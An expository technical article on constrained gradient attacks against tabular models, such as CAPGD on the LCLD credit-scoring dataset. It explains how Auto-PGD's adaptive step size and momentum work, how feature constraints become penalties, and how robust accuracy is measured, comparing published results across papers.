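# Adaptive step sizes and momentum in constrained gradient attacks on tabular models

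## Gradient attacks on tabular data with feature constraints

Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) tests how easily small changes to a row of tabular data can mislead a neural network. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy introduced it in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024). It adds the step-size rule and momentum of Auto-PGD, a 2020 attack on image classifiers, to Constrained PGD (CPGD), an earlier attack whose altered rows are meant to obey the rules of the domain. CPGD and Auto-PGD both extend projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack on neural networks.

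Tabular data are records with named columns, or features. A lender's table has one row per loan application, with features such as the loan amount, the term in months and the number of open credit accounts. The running example is LCLD, a credit-scoring dataset built from the public records of the American company Lending Club. A model trained on it predicts, at the time of the request, whether the borrower will repay in full or the lender will write the loan off. Lenders wrote off about a fifth of the loans in the dataset.

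An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified row that the model puts in the wrong class. Here, the original is a loan application that belongs in the write-off class, and the model classifies the altered copy as "fully paid". Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set three conditions: the class with the highest score is no longer the correct one, the altered input lies within a distance ε of the original, and it belongs to the domain of permitted inputs. The third condition is the hard one to meet for loan applications, but it is easy for images, where any pixel value between 0 and 1 is valid.

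All the gradient attacks discussed here are white-box attacks, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as attacks that assume full knowledge of the machine-learning system. Few loan applicants would have such knowledge. NIST acknowledges that the assumption is very strong but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, which introduced CPGD, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) assume that an attacker on a tabular model knows the model, its parameters, the features and all the constraints, but can change only some features and submit only rows that satisfy every constraint.

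### The PGD update

A loss function measures how badly a classifier does on one input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the correct class is "write-off" and the model gives it a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22; at 40% it is 0.92. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it.

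Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the attacker's task as a maximisation: among all permitted changes to the input, find the one with the highest loss. PGD approaches that maximum in small steps. In the notation of Croce and Hein, adapted to a classifier $h$, a row $x$ and its correct class $y$, one step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\nabla \ell(h(x^{(k)}), y)\right)$$

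Here $x^{(k)}$ is the row after $k$ steps and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ has one number per feature, the rate at which the loss would rise if only that feature increased slightly. The step size $\eta^{(k)}$ sets how far the row moves in the direction of the gradient. Too large a step jumps over the good region, and too small a step may never reach it.

The set $S$ contains every point within radius ε of the original row, and the projection $P_S$ moves any point outside $S$ to the nearest point inside it. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy measure distance with the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, and set ε to 0.5. If a step moves two rescaled features by 0.6 and 0.8, the total distance is 1.0, twice the radius. The projection then halves the changes to 0.3 and 0.4 without altering the direction of the move.

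The gradient step depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues limit the largest change to any single pixel, so they step along the sign of the gradient, which moves every pixel by the same amount. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, found that the final losses were tightly clustered, and conjectured from this that attacks relying on gradients alone would not find much better maxima. The conjecture may not carry over to tabular data such as loan applications, whose features must satisfy constraints that their images did not have.

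### Constraints and penalties

Distance is a poor guide to whether a changed row still makes sense. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) review 53 studies in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* and give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a riskier borrower, so a rejection would be correct. Attacks designed for images can also produce rows that could not describe a real person. When *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied one such attack, HopSkipJump, without constraints, values in the categorical "State" column reached 247,739.

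CPGD and CAPGD work with four kinds of constraint. Immutability fixes the features that an attacker cannot change; in LCLD these are the 19 features under Lending Club's own control. Bounds give each feature a lowest and a highest value, which the authors took from the extremes in the training data. Type says whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical. The fourth kind covers numerical relations between features, and LCLD has ten of them, seven of them non-linear. One ties the monthly instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

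$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

An attack that lowers the amount and leaves the instalment alone has broken this rule, however small the change.

The first three kinds are easier to enforce than relations. An attack can mask immutable features so that they never change, clip values to their bounds, and round them to their type. Dyrmishi and colleagues list these as the usual techniques. Relations are harder because changing one feature can make another one wrong. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore wrote a small formal language for them. Each rule compares arithmetic expressions built from features and constants, and "and" and "or" can join these comparisons into longer rules. An expression can also use a feature's value in the original row, so a rule for network traffic data can require that an attacker never reduce the number of connections.

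The worked example in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* comes from LCLD. A loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the applicant's open accounts must not outnumber the total accounts:

$$\omega_1 = \big((\text{term} = 36) \vee (\text{term} = 60)\big) \wedge (\text{open} \le \text{total})$$

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A gradient attack cannot use this formula directly, because a rule that is either true or false has no slope to follow. CPGD replaces each rule with a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

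| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b + \tau)$, with $\tau$ a tiny constant |
| $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ | sum of the two penalties |
| $\omega_1$ or $\omega_2$ | smaller of the two penalties |

(One sentence in the paper's appendix has min where the inequality needs max. The table and the worked example next to it have max, and only max gives a violation a positive penalty.)

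Applied to the lending rule, the translation gives

$$\text{penalty} = \min\big(\lvert \text{term} - 36 \rvert,\ \lvert \text{term} - 60 \rvert\big) + \max(0,\ \text{open} - \text{total})$$

For a row with a term of 36 months, 8 open accounts and 20 accounts in total, the first part is min(0, 24) = 0 and the second is max(0, −12) = 0, so the penalty is 0 and the row is valid. For a row with a term of 40 months, 23 open accounts and 20 in total, the first part is min(4, 20) = 4 and the second is max(0, 3) = 3, so the penalty is 7.

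The slope of the penalty also indicates how to make an invalid row valid. The penalty falls as a 40-month term moves down towards 36 months or a 50-month term moves up towards 60. If a valid row satisfies the constraint on the accounts with room to spare, a small change in either account feature leaves the penalty at zero, so the attack can follow the classification loss alone there.

### The penalised loss and CPGD

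The simplest way to get valid rows would be to run PGD and then correct its output. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues tried this on LCLD, using a mathematical solver to search near each PGD output for a row that met the constraints. The solver found one for 2.43% of the applications, but the model classified all of these rows correctly, so the correction had undone the attack.

CPGD brings the constraints into the search itself. It maximises a penalised loss, the classification loss minus the sum of the penalties over the whole set of constraints Ω:

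$$\mathcal{L}(x, y, h, \Omega) = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

Suppose the valid row above has a classification loss of 0.22, and the invalid row, which the model misclassifies, has a loss of 0.92. Their penalised losses are 0.22 and 0.92 − 7 = −6.08, so the valid row scores higher even though the model classifies it correctly. This kind of search is meant to find valid rows that the model misclassifies, and one with a classification loss of 0.92 would also have a penalised loss of 0.92.

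A row can have a high penalised loss and still be invalid. For example, a row with a classification loss of 3.0 and a penalty of 0.5 scores 2.5, which is higher than the valid adversarial row's 0.92, but a lender's software would reject the higher-scoring row. The penalty sum also weights all violations equally, so in the penalty of 7 above, one month counts as much as one account. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) attaches adjustable multipliers to the constraints so that the user can enforce some more strictly than others. CPGD's plain sum lacks this control but has no multipliers to tune.

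With the penalised loss in place of the classification loss, the CPGD update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = R_\Omega\left(P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x^{(k)}, y, h, \Omega)\right)\right)$$

The attack starts from the original row, and its step size follows a preset decreasing schedule. The repair operator $R_\Omega$ overwrites certain features so that they satisfy the constraints.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy give this formula, which differs from the one in the 2021 paper. The 2021 attack steps along the sign of the gradient and applies the repair before the projection. Its gradient includes only convex penalties (roughly, those with a single valley), and the repair handles the other constraints. The penalty for the loan term has two valleys, at 36 and 60, so on a strict reading it would not contribute to the gradient.

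Researchers have continued to translate rules into penalties since CPGD. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) does this through CAPGD to attack large pre-trained models for tables.

### Robust accuracy

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy measure an attack's strength by robust accuracy, the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. They draw the rows from the class an attacker would want to escape, which in LCLD is written-off loans. The attack skips rows that the model already misclassifies, and these count as errors. If the attack returns a row that breaks a constraint, the row counts as correctly classified, whatever the model predicts for it.

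Suppose the sample has 1,000 write-offs and the model classifies 700 correctly. The attack changes the model's answer on 300 of the 700, but only 100 of those 300 altered rows are valid. Robust accuracy is then 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Without the validity rule, it would be 40%. The success rate on the rows the model originally classified correctly is 100 out of 700, or about 14%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only when the sample excludes rows the model misclassified before the attack.

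Invalid outputs count as failures because an attacker can't use them. If a lender offers only 36- and 60-month loans, its system would reject an application for a 40-month loan whatever the model predicted. This rule can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the LCLD neural network of the 2021 paper, plain PGD misled the model on 22.20% of the applications and CPGD on 22.03%. But none of PGD's outputs met the constraints, while CPGD produced rows that were both valid and misclassified for 9.85% of the applications.

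Under this rule, we cannot tell from a high robust accuracy alone whether the model is hard to mislead or the attack was just bad at producing valid rows.

### Four suspected weaknesses of CPGD

CPGD succeeded on only 9.85% of the applications. MOEVA, an evolutionary search introduced in the same 2021 paper, succeeded on 97.48% of them against the same model without using gradients. Valid adversarial rows therefore existed for nearly all the applications, and CPGD missed most of them. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy suspected four causes for CPGD's low success rate.

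CPGD's first weakness is its preset step size. The success of a gradient attack depends heavily on the step size, and a schedule fixed in advance may work on one model but fail on another. The second weakness is that CPGD continues in the same way whether the penalised loss is rising or has stalled. Croce and Hein had already criticised ordinary PGD on images for both.

The authors' third suspicion, which is specific to constrained data, is that CPGD does not check between iterations whether the row satisfies the constraints, so the search can get stuck in a region where every row is invalid. This is a little odd because their formula for CPGD includes a repair in every step. However, the repair changes only some features and does not check all the constraints. The 2021 paper is also unclear about when the repair happens, since its introduction describes repairing finished examples.

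Last, CPGD always starts from the original row, whereas image attacks often gain from a random start. Some evidence favors starting from the original, though. In the 2021 paper, MOEVA worked better when it started from copies of the original row than from random rows, because the original already satisfies the constraints.

These conjectures leave out the 2021 paper's explanation for CPGD's worst result. On CTU-13, a table of ordinary and botnet network traffic, CPGD produced no valid adversarial rows. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues attributed this to the 360 constraints, each of which adds a term to the penalised loss, because the gradients of these terms can point in opposing directions. A better step size would not obviously resolve that conflict.

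## How Auto-PGD adapts its step size on image classifiers

By 2020, researchers had published many defences for image classifiers that later attacks broke. They usually tested a new defence with PGD, and the result depended on settings that each team chose. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to remove most of those choices. The user defines the problem by setting the radius, which is the largest change allowed, and sets a budget of $N_{\text{iter}}$ iterations. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs.

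### Three faults in PGD

Croce and Hein found three faults in PGD: it uses a fixed step size, it doesn't adapt to the iteration budget, and it doesn't check whether the loss is rising.

A fixed step size can keep the attack from settling on the best point, even when the loss has a single peak. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 0.03 brighter than in the original, and every step changes the pixel by 0.02. The increase in brightness then alternates between 0.02 and 0.04 indefinitely. A smaller step would get closer to 0.03 but would need more iterations.

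PGD's step size doesn't depend on the iteration budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations begins exactly like a run of 25. In Croce and Hein's runs, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those steps gave no better final result. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.

PGD also continues unchanged when its last twenty steps have not increased the loss. CPGD's preset schedule partly addresses this by shrinking the steps, but on the same timetable for every row, whether or not the loss is still rising.

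Step size matters on tabular data too. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested PGD with several fixed step sizes on tabular cybersecurity data. The attack grew stronger as the step grew, and it was weakest at the conventional step of 0.01, which is the largest radius divided by the number of steps. At that size, PGD did worse than FGSM, a simpler attack that takes one full-length step, and it overtook FGSM only with steps of 0.05 or more. The paper recommends dividing each radius by the number of steps, which is a little puzzling because at the largest radius this gives the same 0.01 step.

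### The update

APGD makes each move in two stages. It first takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $z$, and then mixes that step with the previous move:

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Here $f$ is the loss that the attack maximises. Croce and Hein set α to 0.75, so the new move is three quarters of the PGD step plus a momentum term, which is one quarter of the previous move. They added momentum mainly for the early iterations, when the steps are very large and the direction could otherwise change abruptly. There is no previous move at the first iteration, so that move is a plain PGD step.

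The gradient in the formula supplies only a direction. Under the L∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any one pixel, APGD uses the sign of the gradient, as Mądry and colleagues did. Under L2, it rescales the gradient to length one. Either way, the step size is on the same scale as the radius.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted region. From any point in the region, a step that long lands on or beyond the boundary, and projection moves any point beyond the boundary back onto it. Under L∞, this sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range. The provisional points therefore jump between far corners of the region until APGD shortens the step.

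### Checkpoints

APGD considers shortening the step only at certain iterations, the checkpoints. Croce and Hein define them as fractions $p_j$ of the budget, rounded up to whole iterations:

$$w_j = \lceil p_j N_{\text{iter}} \rceil, \qquad p_0 = 0, \qquad p_1 = 0.22$$

Write $q_j = p_j - p_{j-1}$ for the share of the budget between one checkpoint and the next. Each share then follows from the one before:

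$$q_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\ q_j - 0.03)$$

The first period takes up 22% of the budget. Each later period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, until the length reaches a floor of 6%. The second checkpoint is thus at 0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41 and the third at 0.41 + 0.16 = 0.57. For 100 iterations the full schedule is:

| Checkpoint | Iterations since the last one | Rises in loss needed to keep the step | Smallest possible step in this period |
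|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 2ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/4 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/8 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/16 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/32 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |

The last column assumes that APGD halves the step at every opportunity. A halving at iteration 99 can affect one step at most.

APGD uses its long first period to explore. With a step of 2ε, it can cross the whole region and try points far apart, much as PGD does when restarted from several random points. Croce and Hein take the success of such restarts as evidence that covering the region helps. Small steps raise the loss more often, but by less each time, and they mostly lead toward the nearest local maximum. APGD leaves them until it has roughly located the areas of high loss. The checkpoints then come closer together so that the step can shrink quickly.

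The checkpoints are set as fractions of the iteration budget, so a longer run spends more iterations exploring. With a budget of 1,000 iterations, the first period lasts 220. Croce and Hein found that the loss rose more slowly with larger budgets but ended higher.

### The two conditions for halving

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds. Condition 1 is that too few of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss:

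$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j-1} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x^{(i+1)}) > f(x^{(i)})\right] < \rho\,(w_j - w_{j-1})$$

The bracket counts 1 for every step that raised the loss and 0 for every other step. Croce and Hein set the required share ρ to 0.75, so in the first period of 22 steps the loss must rise at least 17 times. If the attack keeps overshooting a peak, the loss alternately rises and falls, so only about 11 of the 22 steps raise it and the step size is reduced.

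Condition 2 is that the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the attack has found no new highest loss since then:

$$\eta^{(w_{j-1})} = \eta^{(w_j)} \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\max}^{(w_{j-1})} = f_{\max}^{(w_j)}$$

This condition catches a case that counting rises would miss. Suppose the attack cycles through four points, with the loss rising slightly on three steps and dropping back to its starting value on the fourth. Three quarters of the steps raise the loss, which is just enough to satisfy the count, but the highest loss has not changed, so APGD halves the step size anyway. The requirement about the last checkpoint gives a newly halved step size one full period to raise the highest loss before APGD can halve it again for failing to do so.

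### The return to the best point

When APGD halves the step size, it also moves back to $x_{\max}$, the point with the highest loss so far. A smaller step confines the search to a smaller neighbourhood, and Croce and Hein argue that this should be the neighbourhood of the best candidate. After a long period of large steps, the current point may be far from $x_{\max}$. For example, if the loss reached 2.1 at iteration 15 but is 1.4 at iteration 22, small steps from the current point might take the rest of the run to get back to 2.1.

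Momentum depends on the difference between the last two points. After Auto-PGD jumps back to the best point, these are the best point and a point from before the jump. The next move therefore includes a quarter of the jump, which has little to do with the local slope of the loss.

### From the formula to a program

Some details of the schedule vary between implementations. The version of APGD in torchattacks, a public library of attacks, keeps a separate step size for each image, so one image in a batch can be on its third halving while another still has a step of 2ε. It saves the gradient at the best point so that it doesn't have to recompute it when it returns there. It also halves the step when exactly 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, whereas the published formula would keep it. With 100 iterations, this matters only if exactly 12 of the 16 steps between iterations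 41 and 57 raised the loss.

Rounding has a larger effect. The published formula rounds each checkpoint up, while torchattacks rounds the period lengths down. The two schedules agree at 100 iterations, but at 50 the formula puts checkpoints at 11, 21, 29, 35, 40, 44, 47 and 50, while torchattacks puts them at 11, 21, 30, 38 and 45. Two runs reported as "APGD with 50 steps" may therefore be rather different attacks, and the discrepancy matters for short runs such as CAPGD's ten iterations.

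### Results on 43 image models

Croce and Hein first tested four models, two trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and two on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached the highest loss at every budget and almost always the lowest robust accuracy, while PGD's loss levelled off below APGD's at every step size.

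The wider comparison covers 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, including some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It compares APGD with six variants of PGD, which combine three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with momentum or no momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts.

Croce and Hein repeated the comparison with three losses: cross-entropy, the CW loss, and their own difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. The CW loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. DLR divides the CW loss by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on a two-class model, such as one that separates repaid loans from write-offs.

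| Loss | Models on which APGD beat the best of six PGD variants | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The last column is for the variant that most often came out best among the six. The count of models is a hard test for APGD because it compares APGD with the best variant on each model, which a tester would not know in advance. APGD's margins were small, however. With cross-entropy, two of the 32 models are exact ties in the published results. On 23 of the other 30, APGD won by less than half a percentage point, and its largest win was 1.91 points. I read this mainly as evidence that APGD saves its user from choosing a bad step, since it rarely finds much that a well-chosen fixed step would miss.

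All seven attacks tied at 78.94% on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The model's predictions are so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero for almost every pixel. This leaves the attacks without a direction to step in, so no step-size rule can help them.

Some of the gain came from momentum, which half of the PGD variants also had. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, with cross-entropy and a step of ε/4, robust accuracy was 44.83% under plain PGD, 44.81% under PGD with momentum and 44.56% under APGD. On an MNIST model by Wong and colleagues, the figures were 87.40%, 86.30% and 84.74%. Adding momentum to PGD therefore lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 percentage points on the first model and 1.10 on the second. The rest of the gain came from the adaptive step and the return to the best point, whose effects the comparison does not separate.

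### Where APGD lost

With cross-entropy, another attack beat APGD on 11 models. The gap was less than 0.1 points on five of them and more than two points on the other six. On all six, the best attack was plain PGD with the extreme step size of 2ε, which did worse than smaller steps on most other models.

Croce and Hein attribute this to masked gradients. A defence masks gradients when it changes the loss so that following the gradient no longer leads towards adversarial examples, although they still exist. PGD with a step of 2ε then works as a kind of partly guided random search, and may find an adversarial example that smaller steps up the loss would never reach. APGD starts with the same step but halves it when progress stalls, which is the wrong response here.

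On a model by Zhang and Xu, PGD with the extreme step reduced robust accuracy to 62.52%, while APGD reduced it only to 69.36%. Both figures greatly overstated the model's robustness, since AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in the same paper, reduced accuracy to 36.45%. Two of the four are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a form of DLR that targets particular wrong classes. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that changes the prediction, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. On the nine MNIST models, neither version of APGD did better than Square Attack. This result is similar to, but less pronounced than, the one on loan applications, where MOEVA outperformed CPGD.

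### Near-ties under L2

CAPGD measures distance with the L2 norm, and under L2 the adaptive step made almost no difference on images. Croce and Hein compared APGD with the same six variants on six models trained for L2 robustness. With all three losses, APGD was within 0.05 percentage points of the best variant on every model, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. The step size hardly mattered either, since the best and worst variants were never more than 0.4 points apart.

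These results cover only six models, and the attacks did not have to respect relations between features. Still, they are the image results closest to CAPGD's own setting, and they give little reason to expect a large gain from the adaptive step alone. If CAPGD does much better than CPGD, the cause is probably something that images lack, or CAPGD's particular schedule.

### Later attacks that keep or replace the rule

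Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept APGD's step-size rule and changed the direction of the step. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) uses the same initial step of 2ε, the same checkpoints and the same two conditions. In place of the gradient and the momentum term it follows

$$s^{(k)} = \nabla f(x^{(k)}) + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}$$

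where $s^{(k-1)}$ is the previous direction and the weight $\beta^{(k)}$ depends on how the gradient has changed since the last point. APGD always gives the previous move a weight of one quarter. ACG recomputes its weight at every iteration and allows it to be negative. On a return to the best point, ACG also restores the point and the direction that came before it, which avoids APGD's side effect of carrying the jump into the next move.

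Yamamura and colleagues tested both attacks under L∞ on 64 models from RobustBench, a public collection of defended image classifiers. With the CW loss and five restarts each, ACG had the higher success rate on all but one model. A single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the models, with nearly the same amount of computation per iteration. The differences in success rate were again modest, ranging on the 17 CIFAR-100 models from 0.21 points in APGD's favour to 1.01 in ACG's. APGD's success rate rose quickly and then nearly stopped rising, while ACG's was still climbing at the end of the run. Because both attacks used the same step-size rule, this suggests that the direction of APGD's steps limits its search.

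*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) addresses the same weakness in PGD, that steps along the sign of the gradient may fail to converge even on convex problems. It replaces Auto-PGD's step-size rule by scaling the steps with the gradients accumulated over the run, so it doesn't need checkpoints or a count of how often the loss rose.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) defend the fixed step in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. With a fixed step and no momentum, PGD's next move depends only on its current point, so if it returns to a point, it will repeat the same loop forever. They store a short code for each point and stop the attack at the first repetition. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD, with up to 96% fewer iterations.

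They then compared PGD at a fixed step of ε/4 with APGD on seven CIFAR models, giving each attack 500 iterations per image. Robust accuracy was lower under PGD on five of the models, by more than seven points on four of them. This would overturn the 2020 result if it held up.

Those four large gaps may be unreliable. The 2020 comparison also included one of the models, by Carmon and colleagues, with the same loss, radius and budget. The PGD results nearly match, at 62.02% in 2025 and 61.86% in 2020, but for APGD, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% and Croce and Hein report 61.47%. Since PGD barely changed, the unexplained difference of almost eight points for APGD suggests a problem with how it was run in 2025. On the three models without a large gap, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and APGD was stronger on two.

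Doldo and colleagues have a better case when they call the 2020 baseline not completely fair. Croce and Hein gave PGD five runs of 100 iterations, and a run caught in a loop wasted its remaining iterations. An attack that jumps to a new random point as soon as it detects a loop makes better use of the same budget. In Doldo and colleagues' results, these jumps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run that stopped instead. The difference is small, but many of APGD's gains over PGD in 2020 were no larger.

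Doldo and colleagues found loops only on the boundary of the permitted region. They suspect this is because images have thousands of pixels, which puts nearly all of the region's volume close to its boundary. A loan application has far fewer features, so peaks inside the region, where a shrinking step would help most, may be more common in tabular data, though Doldo and colleagues tested only images.

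### APGD in current evaluations

Researchers still use Croce and Hein's APGD almost unchanged, mostly as part of AutoAttack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector for adversarial images, runs AutoAttack with its default schedule but has to set a step size of 0.002 for its PGD tests. Others run APGD alone with less computation. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) runs it for 50 steps with one restart, and the torchattacks library defaults to ten steps.

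In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a new defence mainly with the version of AutoAttack for models with random components. Such a model can give a different gradient each time, so the attack averages 20 gradients before every step. The defence kept 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, but only 70.59% on adversarial images that ordinary PGD had made against a different model. Habibi and colleagues therefore do not treat the AutoAttack figure as a worst case, and they expect that stronger attacks may lower it further.

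## One CAPGD update: gradient, momentum, projection and repair

CAPGD keeps Auto-PGD's two-stage move, but it climbs the penalised loss instead of the classification loss and ends with a repair. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Simonetto and colleagues give the update as

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}'(x^{(k)})\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = R_\Omega\left(P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)\right)$$

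where $\mathcal{L}'$ is short for the penalised loss and α is 0.75, Auto-PGD's value. One iteration computes the gradient, takes a trial step, projects it, mixes it with the previous displacement, projects again and repairs the result.

### The length of the gradient

The step size fixes how far the row moves only if the gradient has a fixed length. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 0.03 per unit of one feature and 0.04 per unit of another, and the step size is 1, which is CAPGD's starting value (2ε) at a radius of 0.5. The trial move then depends on what the attack does with the gradient:

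| Direction of the step | Trial move | Length of the move | Length if the loss were 100 times steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 5 |
| Gradient divided by its L2 norm | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Sign of the gradient | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Under an L2 radius, the step size equals the distance moved only if the gradient is divided by its L2 norm. The length of a sign step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, but it grows with the number of features changed. In LCLD, 28 of the 47 features can change, so a sign step of size 1 could have an L2 length of 5.3.

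The versions of the paper differ on whether the gradient is normalized. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an early preprint on the same attack, uses the symbol "sgn" in the step, which normally means the sign, but defines it as the gradient divided by its L2 norm. The June 2024 preprint and the published paper omit the symbol and multiply the raw gradient by the step size.

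With a raw gradient, the step-size rule would lose most of its control over the attack. For example, a model might give the correct class a probability of 99.9%. With two classes, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the two scores is the probability of the wrong class, here 0.001. If moving the row by one unit changes that gap by 5, the gradient has a length of 0.005. Ten steps of size 1 would cover about 0.05, a tenth of the radius, and halving the step size would shorten them further.

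Penalties can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the network receives the loan term on a scale where 36 months is 0 and 60 months is 1, while the penalty is still measured in months. The penalty for an invalid term then has a slope of 24 on that scale. A raw trial step would be at least 24 long at the start and, after the step size is halved three times, still at least 3 long, or six times the radius. Projection would put the row in nearly the same place each time, so halving the step size would change very little.

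Taking the gradient to have length one is therefore the more sensible reading. It agrees with the 2023 definition and with Auto-PGD under L2, and it makes the starting step of 2ε equal to the width of the permitted region.

The documentation of the released CAPGD attack has no entry for how it scales the gradient. CAPGD is part of TabularBench, a benchmark with more than 200 models across five datasets (Simonetto, 2024, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*). Its documented parameters largely repeat those of APGD in torchattacks, and according to TabularBench's guide for contributors, *Attacks*, the library's attacks follow the same structure as those in torchattacks. The evidence that the gradient is scaled to length one comes from the papers, and only the source code could confirm it for the released attack.

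Some of TabularBench's defaults also come from image attacks. By default, it runs CAPGD under L∞ with a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, which on an image is eight of the 255 steps in brightness. The paper's experiments used L2 and a radius of 0.5. TabularBench also offers the DLR loss, which needs at least three classes, although the library's documentation for the combined attack that includes CAPGD describes the labels as "only binary for now".

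The changes between 2023 and 2024 seem to go beyond notation. On one network that detects phishing addresses, robust accuracy under MOEVA was 23.6% in both papers, which suggests that the model and the rows were the same. Under CPGD, it was 21.7% in the 2023 preprint and 92.8% in the published paper. Simonetto and colleagues do not discuss the earlier figure in the later paper. A different gradient scale or a different schedule of step sizes could produce such a gap.

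### What a fixed length leaves open

A gradient scaled to length one can still point mostly towards satisfying the constraints. The invalid loan term has a penalty slope of 24. Suppose the classification loss has a slope of 2 along another feature. After scaling, a step of size 1 moves the term by 0.997 and the other feature by 0.083, so nearly the whole step goes towards making the row valid. This may be right for a row that is far from valid, but the balance depends on the penalty's units, which nobody chose for this purpose.

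Immutable features shorten the step further. Simonetto and colleagues describe scaling the gradient and then applying a mask that sets the entries for these features to zero. If the loss were equally sensitive to all 47 features of LCLD, the 28 that can change would leave the step with √(28/47), or 77%, of its length. If the model relied mainly on features that Lending Club controls, such as its own risk grade, much less would remain. Scaling after the mask would avoid this shortening, but in the 2023 description the mask comes after the scaling.

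### Why CAPGD projects twice

The first projection keeps the trial step within the radius, as in PGD. The second is needed because momentum can push the row out again. If the current row and the projected trial row both lie within the radius, so does every point on the line between them, including the point three quarters of the way along. But the update also adds a quarter of the previous displacement, which can move the row outside the radius.

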